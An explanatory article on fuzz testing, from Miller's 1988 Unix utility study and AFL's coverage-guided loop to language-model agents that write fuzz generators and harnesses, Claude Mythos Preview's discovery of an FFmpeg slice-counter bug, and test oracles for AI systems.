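# Fuzz testing of software and of AI systems that learn or change

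## What fuzzing is, and what it assumes about the system under test

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is a way of testing software in which a tool generates large numbers of inputs, many of them deliberately malformed, runs a program on each and checks for unintended behaviour. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, defines it as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs the program expects. Programmers mostly test with the inputs they had in mind while writing the code, and fuzzing covers some of the others. Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco use it to find security holes before attackers do, and attackers also use it to find them.

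Researchers have since applied fuzzing to neural networks and AI agents, but it was first used on much simpler programs and still relies on assumptions that suit those programs.

### The 1988 class project

During a thunderstorm one night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home on his office Unix machine over a dial-up phone line. Noise on the line kept inserting stray characters into his commands. That was normal for modems of the day, but he was surprised that the noise crashed programs, including utilities that everybody used. He added the problem to the project list for his graduate course on operating systems and, as he recalled in his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* (2008), chose the word "fuzz" to suggest random, unstructured data. Three groups of students tried the project, and only one, Lars Fredriksen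 and Bryan So, got any programs to crash.

Their tool, fuzz, printed a stream of random characters, which the tester fed to a utility. The streams came in twelve varieties: all characters or only printable ones, with or without the zero byte, at lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 characters. A second tool, ptyjig, passed the random characters to programs that need a terminal, such as screen editors. Scripts ran each utility in turn and checked for the memory dump that Unix leaves after a crash.

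Miller, Fredriksen and So tested 88 utilities on six versions of Unix, and one command shell on a seventh, for *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989, published in a journal in 1990). Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung on each of the six systems. The programs that failed included vi and emacs, the most popular editors of the time. IBM's AIX, which had gone through commercial product testing, had the lowest failure rate, 24.5%.

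They then traced the failures to their causes wherever they had the source code. Misuse of arrays and pointers was among the most common causes. The utility cb, which tidies up C code, copied characters into an array until it reached a particular character, and never checked whether the array was full. A long enough line of random characters ran past the end of the array and overwrote other memory. The Internet worm of 1988 had used an input routine with the same weakness as one of its main ways into computers. Other programs ignored error codes, or treated characters as signed numbers, so that an unusual byte became a negative index into a table.

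The string `!o%8f` triggered the oddest bug, which was in the shell csh. In csh, an exclamation mark means "repeat the last command that began with this text". No command matched, so csh built an error message containing the text and passed it to a printing routine. The routine treated `%8f` as an instruction to print a number, but csh hadn't supplied one, and the program crashed. A programmer probably wouldn't have thought to test that string. The testers then wrote a variant by hand that specified a number 888,888,888 characters wide, and most versions of csh printed spaces seemingly without end.

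Miller has repeated the exercise with new students ever since. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found failure rates of 15–43% on commercial Unix systems, 9% on Linux and 6% for the free GNU utilities, and many of the 1990 bugs were still there. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) reported crashes in only 7% of command-line tools, but crashes or hangs in 22 of 30 graphical programs. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) found failure rates of 12% on Linux, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD. The rates are only roughly comparable because the set of utilities changed between studies, but Linux and MacOS had both got worse. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter on the series, does not explain why.

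### The loop and its vocabulary

A fuzzer is a tool that tests a program, called the target, in a loop. It generates an input, runs the target on it, observes what happens, records anything unusual, and starts again. A campaign is one continuous run of this loop with a stated budget of time or tests.

Miller's tool made each input from scratch. Most later fuzzers start from existing inputs, called seeds, and change them slightly. A fuzzer's corpus is the collection of inputs it keeps to modify. For an image library, a good starting corpus is a handful of small, varied image files. "Seed" also means the number that starts a random number generator, which produces the same sequence each time it starts from the same number. In the general algorithm that Manès and colleagues set out, the fuzzer also updates its corpus after each round based on what it observed, which the 1988 tool did not do.

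Few targets accept raw input directly, so testers write a harness, code that delivers the generated input to the part of the program they want to test. Ptyjig was an early harness. In libFuzzer, a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compiler tools, the harness is a short function that receives an array of bytes and passes them to the library under test.

An oracle is the rule for deciding whether an observed output is a failure. Miller used a very crude oracle, under which a program fails only if it crashes or hangs. A compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin when asked to translate a Java program, an example from *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) in the same textbook, would pass.

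Fuzzers also differ in how much information they use about the target. Black-box fuzzing uses only inputs and outputs, as Miller's did. Greybox fuzzing adds lightweight measurements of each run, usually of which code it executed, so that the fuzzer can keep inputs that reached new code. White-box fuzzing analyses the program's logic, for example by working out what input would make an "if" statement take its other branch. It is powerful but slow, and according to the textbook no fuzzer in common use relies on it. The boundaries are blurry, as Manès and colleagues acknowledge, but *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) still treats their classification as the field's standard.

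### Four assumptions

A tester who feeds noise to a Unix utility relies on four things, usually without needing to say so.

Fuzzing assumes that the same input gives the same output. If it does, a saved input that crashed the program will crash it again, and somebody can find the bug. Miller's students gave fuzz an option to fix the random seed for this reason, and the 1995 team could feed the same streams to newer systems. The LLVM project tells users to make the code under test "as deterministic as possible", and gives as a problem case the XML library libxml, which uses random numbers inside one of its data structures. If those numbers depend on the clock, two nearly identical inputs can take different paths through the code, the fuzzer counts the difference as new behaviour, and the corpus fills with near-duplicates. An exception appeared in the 1990 study too. When told to suspend itself,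 Emacs resets the terminal, tidies up, and then stops. A quit character that arrives during the tidying kills it, so the crash depends on timing as well as on the characters.

Fuzzing assumes that running a test does not alter the target. A utility starts afresh each time, so the order of the tests doesn't matter. LibFuzzer runs many inputs inside one process for speed, so one test can affect the next. LLVM therefore advises against using it on libraries with significant state that isn't reset between runs. If one input corrupts memory without any visible effect and a later, harmless input sets off the crash, the fuzzer saves the harmless input instead of the one that corrupted memory.

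Fuzzing assumes that a failure can be recognised. Crashes are easy to recognise, but Miller and colleagues noticed that many of the programs that didn't crash had stopped with no error message, or with one that was difficult to interpret. The study counted all of these as successes, which was reasonable for a low-effort test of reliability but would be a poor way to test whether the programs were correct.

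Finally, fuzzing assumes that the version tested is the version used. That assumption was already shaky in 1990. The utility join crashed under SunOS 4.0 but not under SunOS 3.2, and some pointer errors that crashed a Sun workstation at once did no immediate harm on a VAX. The assumptions can also conflict. To make a target repeatable, LLVM recommends compiling a special version in which the random number generator always starts from zero. The switch for this, `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION`, gives testers repeatable results, but for a version that should not be shipped.

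With ordinary software these are nuisances, and a competent tester can work around them. AI systems violate the same assumptions in normal operation.

### What an AI system consists of

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times.

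A language model is a neural network trained to predict text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, called the context, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The surrounding software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens.

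Developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a customer database. Hydari and Iqbal describe its state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the surrounding environment. In each turn, the model generates text from this state, the software interprets that text as an action, and the environment returns an observation. All of this is added to the state for the next turn.

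Most deployed language models keep the same weights from one release to the next, however many people use them. The material around the weights does change: the context of the current conversation, notes the system saves to memory and reads back later, and skills, which are instructions or bits of code that an agent stores for reuse. The company also replaces the model from time to time, possibly without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers can put a new version behind the same model name. So the version tested may not be the version used, even if the model learns nothing during use.

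### From fixed programs to self-modifying ones

Fuzzing targets can be ordered by how much they change. Fixed, deterministic programs are at the low end, and all four assumptions hold well enough for them.

The next case is a trained model with random sampling. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question gets different answers. In principle, the tester can easily prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the random number generator and the numerical environment fully determines the output. The tester can also set the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

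Even at temperature zero, a model may not repeat its output, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *GYROval* (2026) reports the lab's finding that 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Services process many users' requests together in batches, and according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order of addition depends on the batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. With software that keeps the order constant across batches, all 1,000 completions were identical. Testers can use such software if they run the model on their own machines, but generally not if they reach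 it through a company's service, where other customers' requests can therefore affect the test results.

The crash-or-hang oracle is also of little use for language models, because they hardly ever crash and their false answers look just like true ones.

Small differences between runs grow when an agent acts over many steps. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent given the same message may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another and recommend passing the case to a human in a third. One test can also affect the next. If the agent issues a credit to a real account, the next test begins with a different balance. Fixing the random seed does not help, because a webpage or database can still change. The tester needs snapshots of the environment, simulated tools or recorded responses, and must then judge how closely these match the real environment and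 tools.

When a system has memory, each test may leave a record that affects the next, so the query alone no longer determines the answer, even approximately. From here on, the target is an adaptive system, one whose response to an input can change with use. One remedy is to treat the memory as part of the input. U-Fuzz, the fuzzer in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), defines a seed as a saved memory state plus a query. It leaves the original memory unchanged by testing isolated copies of that state, or by rebuilding the state in a separate session by replaying the agent's history.

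The most changeable systems update their own weights, code or instructions while in use, so the version tested may stop existing soon after the test. In *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems*, Schumann and Taramarcaz contrast adaptive systems with conventional programs, which return to the same initial state before each new input, so a tester can treat the inputs separately and sample from them. An adaptive system starts each input in the state the last one left it in, so the tester has to test sequences of inputs. With a thousand possible inputs, a program that resets has a thousand possible tests, but a system that does not reset has 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten inputs.

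Their best example is the Microsoft chatbot Tay, which became more and more racist as people chatted with it. Its behaviour depended on conversations that had not yet happened when it was released. Their other example, an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men, fits less well. They say it was initially trained on data about past applicants, so a tester could in principle have found the bias before anyone used the tool.

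Schumann and Taramarcaz consider an adaptive system deterministic given its entire history of interactions, even though it looks unpredictable to someone who sees only the latest input. For a language model, determinism also requires controlling the sampling and the batches. A tester who can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the system's complete state, can start many tests from that state. Each result holds for the system as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

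## Generating inputs and steering them by feedback

Later fuzzers improved on the 1988 tool by generating inputs that get further into the program and by using measurements of each run to decide what to try next.

### Random, mutated and generated inputs

Purely random bytes take no preparation, and they worked for testing Unix utilities, which accept almost any text. But most programs that read structured files reject malformed ones early. A PNG image, for example, begins with eight fixed bytes, so a random file passes the first check only about once in 2⁶⁴ tries.

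Mutation starts from a valid sample and changes it slightly, so the program is less likely to reject the result as malformed. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes a hypothetical image library that accepts one in ten mutated copies of a valid image, but only one in 100,000 mutated copies of an invalid one. Mutation is useful when the tester can collect sample files and the format tolerates small changes. It is less useful for testing a compiler, because changing a random character in a program usually just causes a syntax error.

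For compilers and databases, testers often write generators, which build inputs from scratch. The simplest kind follows a grammar, a set of rules such as "an expression is a number, or two expressions joined by a plus sign". The generator picks among the options at random until the text is complete, and the result always has valid syntax. But a compiler may still reject a grammatical expression such as `x + 1` if the program never declared `x`, or declared it as text. A typed generator therefore tracks which variables exist and their types, and only combines those whose types are compatible.

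Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gives an example from ChocoPy, a small typed version of Python for teaching. One branch of its compiler runs only if the input defines a class and a subclass that overrides one of the class's methods. A random sample from the grammar will hardly ever contain this combination, but a programmer can write a generator that produces it every time. Two well-known generators of this type are CSmith, which writes C programs whose behaviour the language standard fully defines, and SQLancer, which writes database queries that fit the tables they refer to. Neither uses mutation or feedback. Such generators take a lot of work to write, and each suits only one sort of target. A generator that produces only valid programs will also never test how a compiler handles invalid ones.

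Zest, a fuzzer for Java, combines generation with mutation. A generator normally uses random numbers to make its choices. Zest replaces these with a stored string of bytes, so the same bytes always produce the same input. The fuzzer then mutates the bytes, and the generator turns them into a different but still well-formed input. One weakness is that a small change near the start of the string can alter everything after it. If an early byte determines whether the generator writes a loop or a function, changing that byte makes the generator use all the later bytes for different choices.

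### The greybox loop

The best-known greybox fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, by Michal Zalewski. Zalewski (2014), in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious*, described its internals for users who wanted to copy or improve them. AFL repeats five steps:

1. It picks a seed from the corpus. AFL takes seeds in the order it found them, but usually skips any that isn't the smallest and fastest input for some part of the code.
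2. It decides how many mutated copies of the seed to make, a number that Böhme and colleagues call the seed's energy. AFL often makes about 80,000, which takes around a minute.
3. It mutates the seed. AFL first works through the file systematically, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small numbers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest possible integer. It then tries random combinations of changes, and also splices files together.
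4. It runs the target on each copy and records which parts of the code ran.
5. It saves the copy separately if the target crashed. Otherwise, it adds the copy to the corpus if the run reached something new, and discards it if not.

If the tester has no seeds, AFL starts from an empty file. Böhme and colleagues mention that AFL has produced valid JPEG images from an almost empty seed.

To record coverage, AFL adds a few instructions at every branch point when it compiles the target program. It also gives each block of code a random number. Whenever the program enters a block, the added instructions combine its number with that of the previous block, use the result to find an entry in a 64-kilobyte table, and add one to that entry. The table therefore counts edges, which are jumps from one block to another. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks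 but take different edges.

This method is fast but slightly inaccurate. The *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* from AFL++, an extended version of AFL, estimates that in a program with 10,000 branch points, 7% of edges share a table entry with another edge. With 50,000 branch points, the estimate is 30%. The code that Zalewski posted in 2014 also gave the jump from A to B the same entry as the jump from B to A. A later version fixed this by halving the previous block's number before combining it with the current block's.

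AFL also keeps an input if the number of times it takes a known edge falls into a new group for that edge. The eight groups are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. Running a loop twice instead of once is therefore enough for AFL to keep an input, but running it 48 times instead of 47 is not.

An experiment on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files, gives an idea of how much this feedback helps. Starting from a dummy text file, blind mutation reached 265 edges. Keeping inputs that reached new blocks raised the total to 1,130, keeping those that reached new edges raised it to 2,070, and adding the counts raised it to 2,597. That is almost a tenfold difference, though for only one program. AFL++ also reports that keeping only the best input was hardly better than blind fuzzing. A varied corpus lets the fuzzer pursue several features of a file format at once, even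 if no single file could contain them all.

Branch coverage suits ordinary code, but a neural network runs much the same code for every input, so researchers had to devise other measures for neural networks.

### A bug behind four bytes

Böhme and colleagues explain the value of feedback with a toy program that reads four characters and crashes if they are `bad!`. The program checks the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one.

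A blind fuzzer that tries four random bytes has a 1 in 256 chance of getting each one right, so it needs an average of 256⁴ (2³², or about 4.3 billion) runs to get all four right at once.

A greybox fuzzer can find the characters one by one. Suppose that every run starts from the best input so far and replaces one of its four bytes, chosen at random, with a random value. If the best input is `bill`, the fuzzer next needs an "a" in second place. It picks the second byte one time in four and the letter "a" one time in 256, so the chance is 1 in 1,024. When it gets `ball`, the program passes the second check and takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps `ball` as the best input. Each of the four steps takes 1,024 runs on average, so reaching the crash takes an average of 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs. Blind guessing takes about a million times as many, because it has to get all four bytes right in the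 same run.

The calculation assumes that the fuzzer moves on as soon as it finds a better input. If it instead runs a fixed batch of 65,536 mutated copies of each seed before moving on, it needs 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 runs. The ideal batch size for a seed is 1/p, where p is the chance that a single mutation reaches the next new path, but nobody knows p in advance.

AFLFast, a modified version of AFL by Böhme and colleagues, therefore starts with a small batch and doubles it each time it returns to the seed. In the toy program, batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 add up to 1,023 runs, almost exactly the number a step needs on average. In one version of AFLFast, the batch size is the smaller of M and (α/β) × 2ˢ, where α is the batch size AFL would have chosen, β is a constant that keeps the early batches small, s is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, and M is a maximum.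 The exception is that the batch size is zero while more inputs than average have followed the seed's path.

That last rule matters because fuzzers waste most of their effort on a few paths. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in compiled programs. AFL sent only one input down each of 30% of the paths, but between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs down each of the busiest 10%. The busy paths often reject invalid files.

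AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities in GNU binutils, the collection that includes nm. AFL missed three of them in eight 24-hour runs and took about seven times as long to find the other six. Since both tools use the same mutations, Böhme and colleagues expect AFL to eventually find everything AFLFast finds.

All of this depends on the program checking one byte at a time. If it instead compares all four bytes at once, as one 32-bit number, `ball` takes the same branch as `bill` and `zzzz`, so the fuzzer discards it. Changing one byte at a time is then worse than blind guessing, because a fuzzer that starts from `zzzz` discards every copy with one correct byte and never reaches `bad!`. It could replace all four bytes at once, but that takes 4.3 billion runs again. Such comparisons are common in real programs, which often recognise a file format by a fixed number at the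 start of the file.

Fuzzers have several ways around this, and AFL++ includes at least three. LAF-Intel splits large comparisons into single-byte ones when it compiles the target, which brings the number of runs needed back down to about 4,096. CmpLog records the two values in each comparison and looks for one of them in the input. If the program compares `zzzz` with `bad!`, the fuzzer replaces `zzzz` with `bad!` in the input and triggers the crash almost immediately. Auto Dictionary collects constants from the target's code so the fuzzer can insert them into files.

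The original AFL used a cruder method. If flipping any byte in a stretch of a file changed the program's path in the same way, AFL treated the stretch as a single value that the program compared all at once, and saved that value for reuse. This only helps if one of the seeds already contains the right value. Pasting values can also fail if the program transforms its input before the comparison, for example by computing a hash, because neither of the compared values appears in the file.

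### Language models that write fuzzers

Typed generators get past such checks by design, but somebody has to write them. Language models can now do this and much of the other preparation. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which models write seeds, work out message formats from protocol documents, or look for inputs that satisfy a particular condition in the code. One of them, TitanFuzz, has the model write and mutate every test program, which takes a lot of computation if the campaign needs millions of tests. It takes much less if the model writes a generator once and an ordinary computer runs it.

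Vikram tried this with a system called Gentoo. It gives a coding agent (running on Claude Opus 4.5) a terminal, a fuzzing tool and the source code of a Java library. The agent has up to an hour to write a generator, test it in two-minute sessions, look at the inputs it produces and revise it. Each generator cost $7.54 to $12.84 on average, depending on the version of Gentoo. Vikram then ran each generator for three hours, long enough to produce about 200,000 to six million inputs at the measured speeds.

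In two of the three versions, the agent also had a list of branches that led to a lot of other code. In one version the list came from a separate program analysis, and in the other the agent drew it up from the source code. In both, the agent then saw how often its inputs had taken each branch. In ChocoPy's compiler, for example, 822 inputs reached a type check for the plus sign, but only 24 took the branch that led to more code. A program takes that branch only if it adds two lists with different types of contents. This information improved the generators between drafts in 74% of runs. But the agents without it ended up with similar coverage, so most of the benefit came from letting a capable agent read the code and experiment.

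On seven libraries, Vikram compared the generators with human-written ones from earlier research. At least one version of Gentoo reached significantly more branches on four of them, including 31% more on the JavaScript interpreter Rhino. The largest gain was 148% on the compression library Commons Compress, but the baseline was weak because the human-written generator only produced random bytes. On ChocoPy, the best version was only 2% ahead.

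On BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, all three versions reached 54% fewer branches than the human-written generator. The human author had used BCEL's own functions for building valid files. The agents never found these functions, even though they were in the source code. They wrote the files byte by byte, so BCEL rejected many of the files early. However, the agents' generators ran more than six times as fast.

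The second half of the paper's full title, *Fuzzing with Agents? Generators Are All You Need*, refers to another comparison, in which Vikram ran every generator both with Zest's feedback and with random choices. Feedback increased the coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average, and the gain was significant on all seven libraries. For Gentoo's generators, the average change was between −0.1% and +2.0% and never significant. With five repetitions per library, the study could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the human-written generators got.

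Vikram's explanation is that feedback can add little if the generator already produces valid and varied inputs. The human ChocoPy generator fits this explanation, since it was carefully written and gained only 3% from feedback. BCEL doesn't, because Gentoo's generators were poor there and feedback still didn't help. A lack of improvement from feedback therefore doesn't prove that the generator is good. The study also counted branches rather than bugs, which makes "all you need" a rather strong claim.

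With C and C++ libraries, the harness can be a bigger obstacle than the inputs. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zlib. A harness called the compression function correctly but never called the function that adds an optional file header, so no input could make the header-handling code run.

FuzzAgent automates the whole process of fuzzing a library, starting from its source code. Separate agents compile the library, search the web for sample files and dictionaries of useful values, write harnesses, run the fuzzer, and investigate crashes. Another agent finds the largest stretches of code that have not run, works out what is blocking them, and suggests which functions the next harness should call and in what order. For zlib, it found that the harness had to set up a compression stream and then attach a header before compressing the data.

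Lyu and colleagues ran FuzzAgent on 20 libraries for 24 hours each, at an average model cost of $3.17 per library. It reached 179,619 branches, 45.1% more than the harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software and has reported more than 50,000 bugs. It also found 102 new bugs, 90 of which the libraries' maintainers have acknowledged or fixed.

The results varied by library. On the encryption library OpenSSL, the OSS-Fuzz harnesses, which people had prepared, reached almost twice as many branches as FuzzAgent. Across all 20 libraries, FuzzAgent covered only 27% of the roughly 661,000 branches. Switching the language model from DeepSeek V3.2, which the main experiment used, to GLM-5.2 increased coverage by 18%.

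When Lyu and colleagues removed the agent that analysed coverage, their system reached 18.5% fewer branches. This agent's feedback was used to choose which harness to write next, whereas Vikram switched off the feedback used to choose which input to mutate, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gentoo's agents also received statistics from their test runs between drafts. The results suggest that coverage feedback is still useful when agents write the fuzzers, but more for improving the generator or harness than for choosing individual inputs.

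### The FFmpeg bug

Coverage records that a line ran, but not whether it ran with the values that make it fail. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that most online video services use. Automated tools had run the vulnerable line five million times without detecting the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic doesn't say which tools these were or how it arrived at the number.

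Carlini, Cheng and colleagues explain the bug in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The H.264 video format splits each frame into slices made up of blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. While decoding a block, FFmpeg sometimes needs the pixels of the block next to it, but only if both are in the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table with the slice number for every position in the frame.

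Each entry in the table has 16 bits. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, the largest number that fits, to mean "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't cap it. If a frame contains 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. When FFmpeg looks up a position beyond the edge of the frame, it finds 65,535 there and treats a nonexistent block as part of the current slice. It then writes outside the memory it has reserved and crashes. The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

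Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the comparison gives the right answer however many times it runs. AFL's rules also wouldn't steer a fuzzer toward very high slice counts, because AFL puts all counts of 128 or more in the same group. Once it has a frame with 128 slices, it doesn't treat one with 1,000 or 60,000 as progress. As with the four-byte comparison, the feedback doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete miss. But pasting in the right value doesn't work here, because the slice number isn't stored in the file. FFmpeg gets it by counting, so the fuzzer would have to build a frame with 65,536 slices. AFL's other rules make that less likely, since it favors small files and stops any run that takes much longer than usual. A human could have written a generator that produced such frames, but only after thinking of the possibility.

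Mythos Preview found the bug by reading the code. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in essence, to find a security vulnerability. They first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. To avoid finding the same bug repeatedly, they then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated. A typical agent reads the code, identifies a possible problem, and runs the program to check whether the problem is real, sometimes using a debugger or adding code to print what is happening. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects illegal memory access, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its own judgement. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found several other vulnerabilities.

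The slice bug is not very dangerous. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. It is more interesting because fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for so long.

Others have since found the bug with weaker models. The developer of the analysis tool BinCodeQL, who writes as tosanjay, reports that several teams found it from the source code, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find it in the compiled program for under $12. But the bug was public by then, and the instructions told the model to look at H.264. The first attempt failed to connect all the steps, and the developer refined the tool's rules before trying again. The second attempt ended with the bug rated only as plausible, because nobody ran the program to confirm it.

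Models can also use the harnesses that people wrote for fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once from each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash the models could cause. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, compared with 250 to 275 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

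A second FFmpeg bug, in the decoder for an audio format called FastAudio, involved a fuzzer directly. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6* (2026) credits Mythos Preview with finding it. A fuzzed input, delivered through a harness for that decoder, made FFmpeg write past the end of its memory. The decoder calculated the number of audio samples from the size of the incoming packet without checking that the result was reasonable. Anthropic doesn't explain what the model did and what the fuzzer did. In June 2026, FFmpeg released a two-line fix that rejects packets whose size gives an impossible number of samples.

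## Recognising, reproducing and sorting failures

A fuzzer can run a program millions of times, too many for anyone to read every output, so testers need an oracle, which is an automatic check that flags failures. If a calculator answers 2 + 2 with 5, the tester finds out only if the oracle flags it. An oracle can raise a false alarm by flagging correct behaviour, or it can miss a failure. One false alarm in every 10,000 runs adds up to 100 per million, and somebody has to investigate each one.

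### Crashes and memory errors

Crashes are the easiest failures to detect because the operating system reports them. But many memory errors don't cause a crash. If a C program reads the eleventh item of a ten-item array, it usually gets whatever is stored next to the array and carries on. Klees, Ruef and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) that the program crashes only if it has no access to that part of memory.

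AddressSanitizer makes many memory errors visible. It surrounds each array with a forbidden zone and stops the program as soon as the program reads or writes there. It still misses a read that jumps over the zone and lands in another valid array. It also can't detect wrong answers that involve no memory error.

A crash can also be a false alarm if it only happens under unrealistic conditions. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, repeated an experiment with MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. They had to lower the limit on one target program's stack, the memory it uses for function calls, before MemLock found the crashes its developers had reported. The original paper hadn't mentioned the lower limit.

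Python programs rarely have memory errors. They raise exceptions instead, often correctly. `int("hello")` raises a `ValueError` because "hello" isn't a number. If a function that reads dates raised the same exception for a valid date, that would be a bug. The tester can't distinguish these cases from the exception alone.

### Written rules

A tester who knows something about the right answer can write it as a rule. For a program that sorts numbers, one rule is that no number may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list obeys this rule, so the tester also needs a rule that the output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Together, the two rules determine the right answer.

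Most programs are much harder to specify. Suppose a customer-support agent may not refund more than $100 without a manager's approval. A check for this catches an unapproved $500 refund but misses a $90 refund to the wrong customer. It also raises a false alarm if the manager approved a refund by phone and nobody logged the call. A rule against collisions wrongly fails a self-driving car if the test scenario made the collision unavoidable, so testers need a policy for rejecting impossible scenarios.

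### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two systems that should do the same job and looks for cases where their outputs differ, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. NNSmith, a fuzzer for the compilers that turn neural networks into executable code, generates small networks and compares the compiled version's output with that of a reference implementation. Testers can also compare successive versions of the same system.

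Some disagreements are harmless. The JSON data format doesn't settle what `{"a": 1, "a": 2}` means, so one program may read the value of `a` as 1 and another as 2 without either being wrong. Two correct numerical programs may also differ slightly because of rounding, so testers need to allow a difference large enough to avoid false alarms but small enough to catch real errors.

Differential testing also misses any mistake that both systems make, and shared mistakes are more likely if the systems have code or training data in common. And if two image classifiers disagree about whether a photo shows a cat or a fox, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

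### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.234 and π − 1.234. This check uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. A program that mistakes radians for degrees violates this relation, because it returns about 0.022 for the first input and 0.033 for the second. A wrong program can still satisfy the relation, for example by always returning zero.

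DeepRoad, a testing tool for self-driving cars, applies the same idea to photos of roads. It changes the weather in a photo and checks that the steering angle stays about the same. A change in the angle can be a false alarm if the artificial snow hides the lane markings. With language models, a tester might reword a question and expect the same answer. But if the rewording turns "at least ten" into "more than ten", the correct answer may change. The test also misses an error if the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

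### What researchers use in practice

Of 125 studies of fuzzing AI systems published between 2018 and February 2026, 44 used specification-based oracles, which cover both written rules and metamorphic relations. Differential oracles appeared in 35 studies, crash or exception oracles in 26, and inconsistency-based oracles in 25. Inconsistency-based oracles flag suspicious changes in a system's behaviour, such as a classifier changing its label when a photo gets slightly brighter. The counts add up to 130 because some studies used more than one type.

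How researchers recognise a failure depends mostly on what they are testing. Those who test machine-learning libraries and compilers tend to use crashes and differential testing, since these are ordinary software and often have a second implementation to compare with. Those who test trained models more often look for changed predictions or broken rules, and those who test driving systems write safety rules.

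Most of this work is still done by hand. In 62 of the studies, the oracle was based on rules, constraints or thresholds, while only 12 had a reference implementation. Each type of oracle detects only some failures, and rules written for one target often don't work for another. Building oracles is therefore still one of the field's main problems, and it is harder for agents because an oracle may have to assess a whole series of actions.

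### Language models as judges

A language model can check whether an output looks right, even if nobody has written a rule for that case. But it may accept a fluent wrong answer, or flag a correct one because its training data is out of date, for example if a library has changed since.

*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tries to solve this by letting the judge investigate. It tests LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three Python libraries for building agents. A language model first writes tests based on each library's source code, documentation and real-world usage. The tests include checks of what should happen, which the researchers call behavioural probes. LogicHunter runs the tests and discards those that pass. It then removes duplicate failures and those caused by the test code itself, and sends the rest to an agent called the Agentic Oracle.

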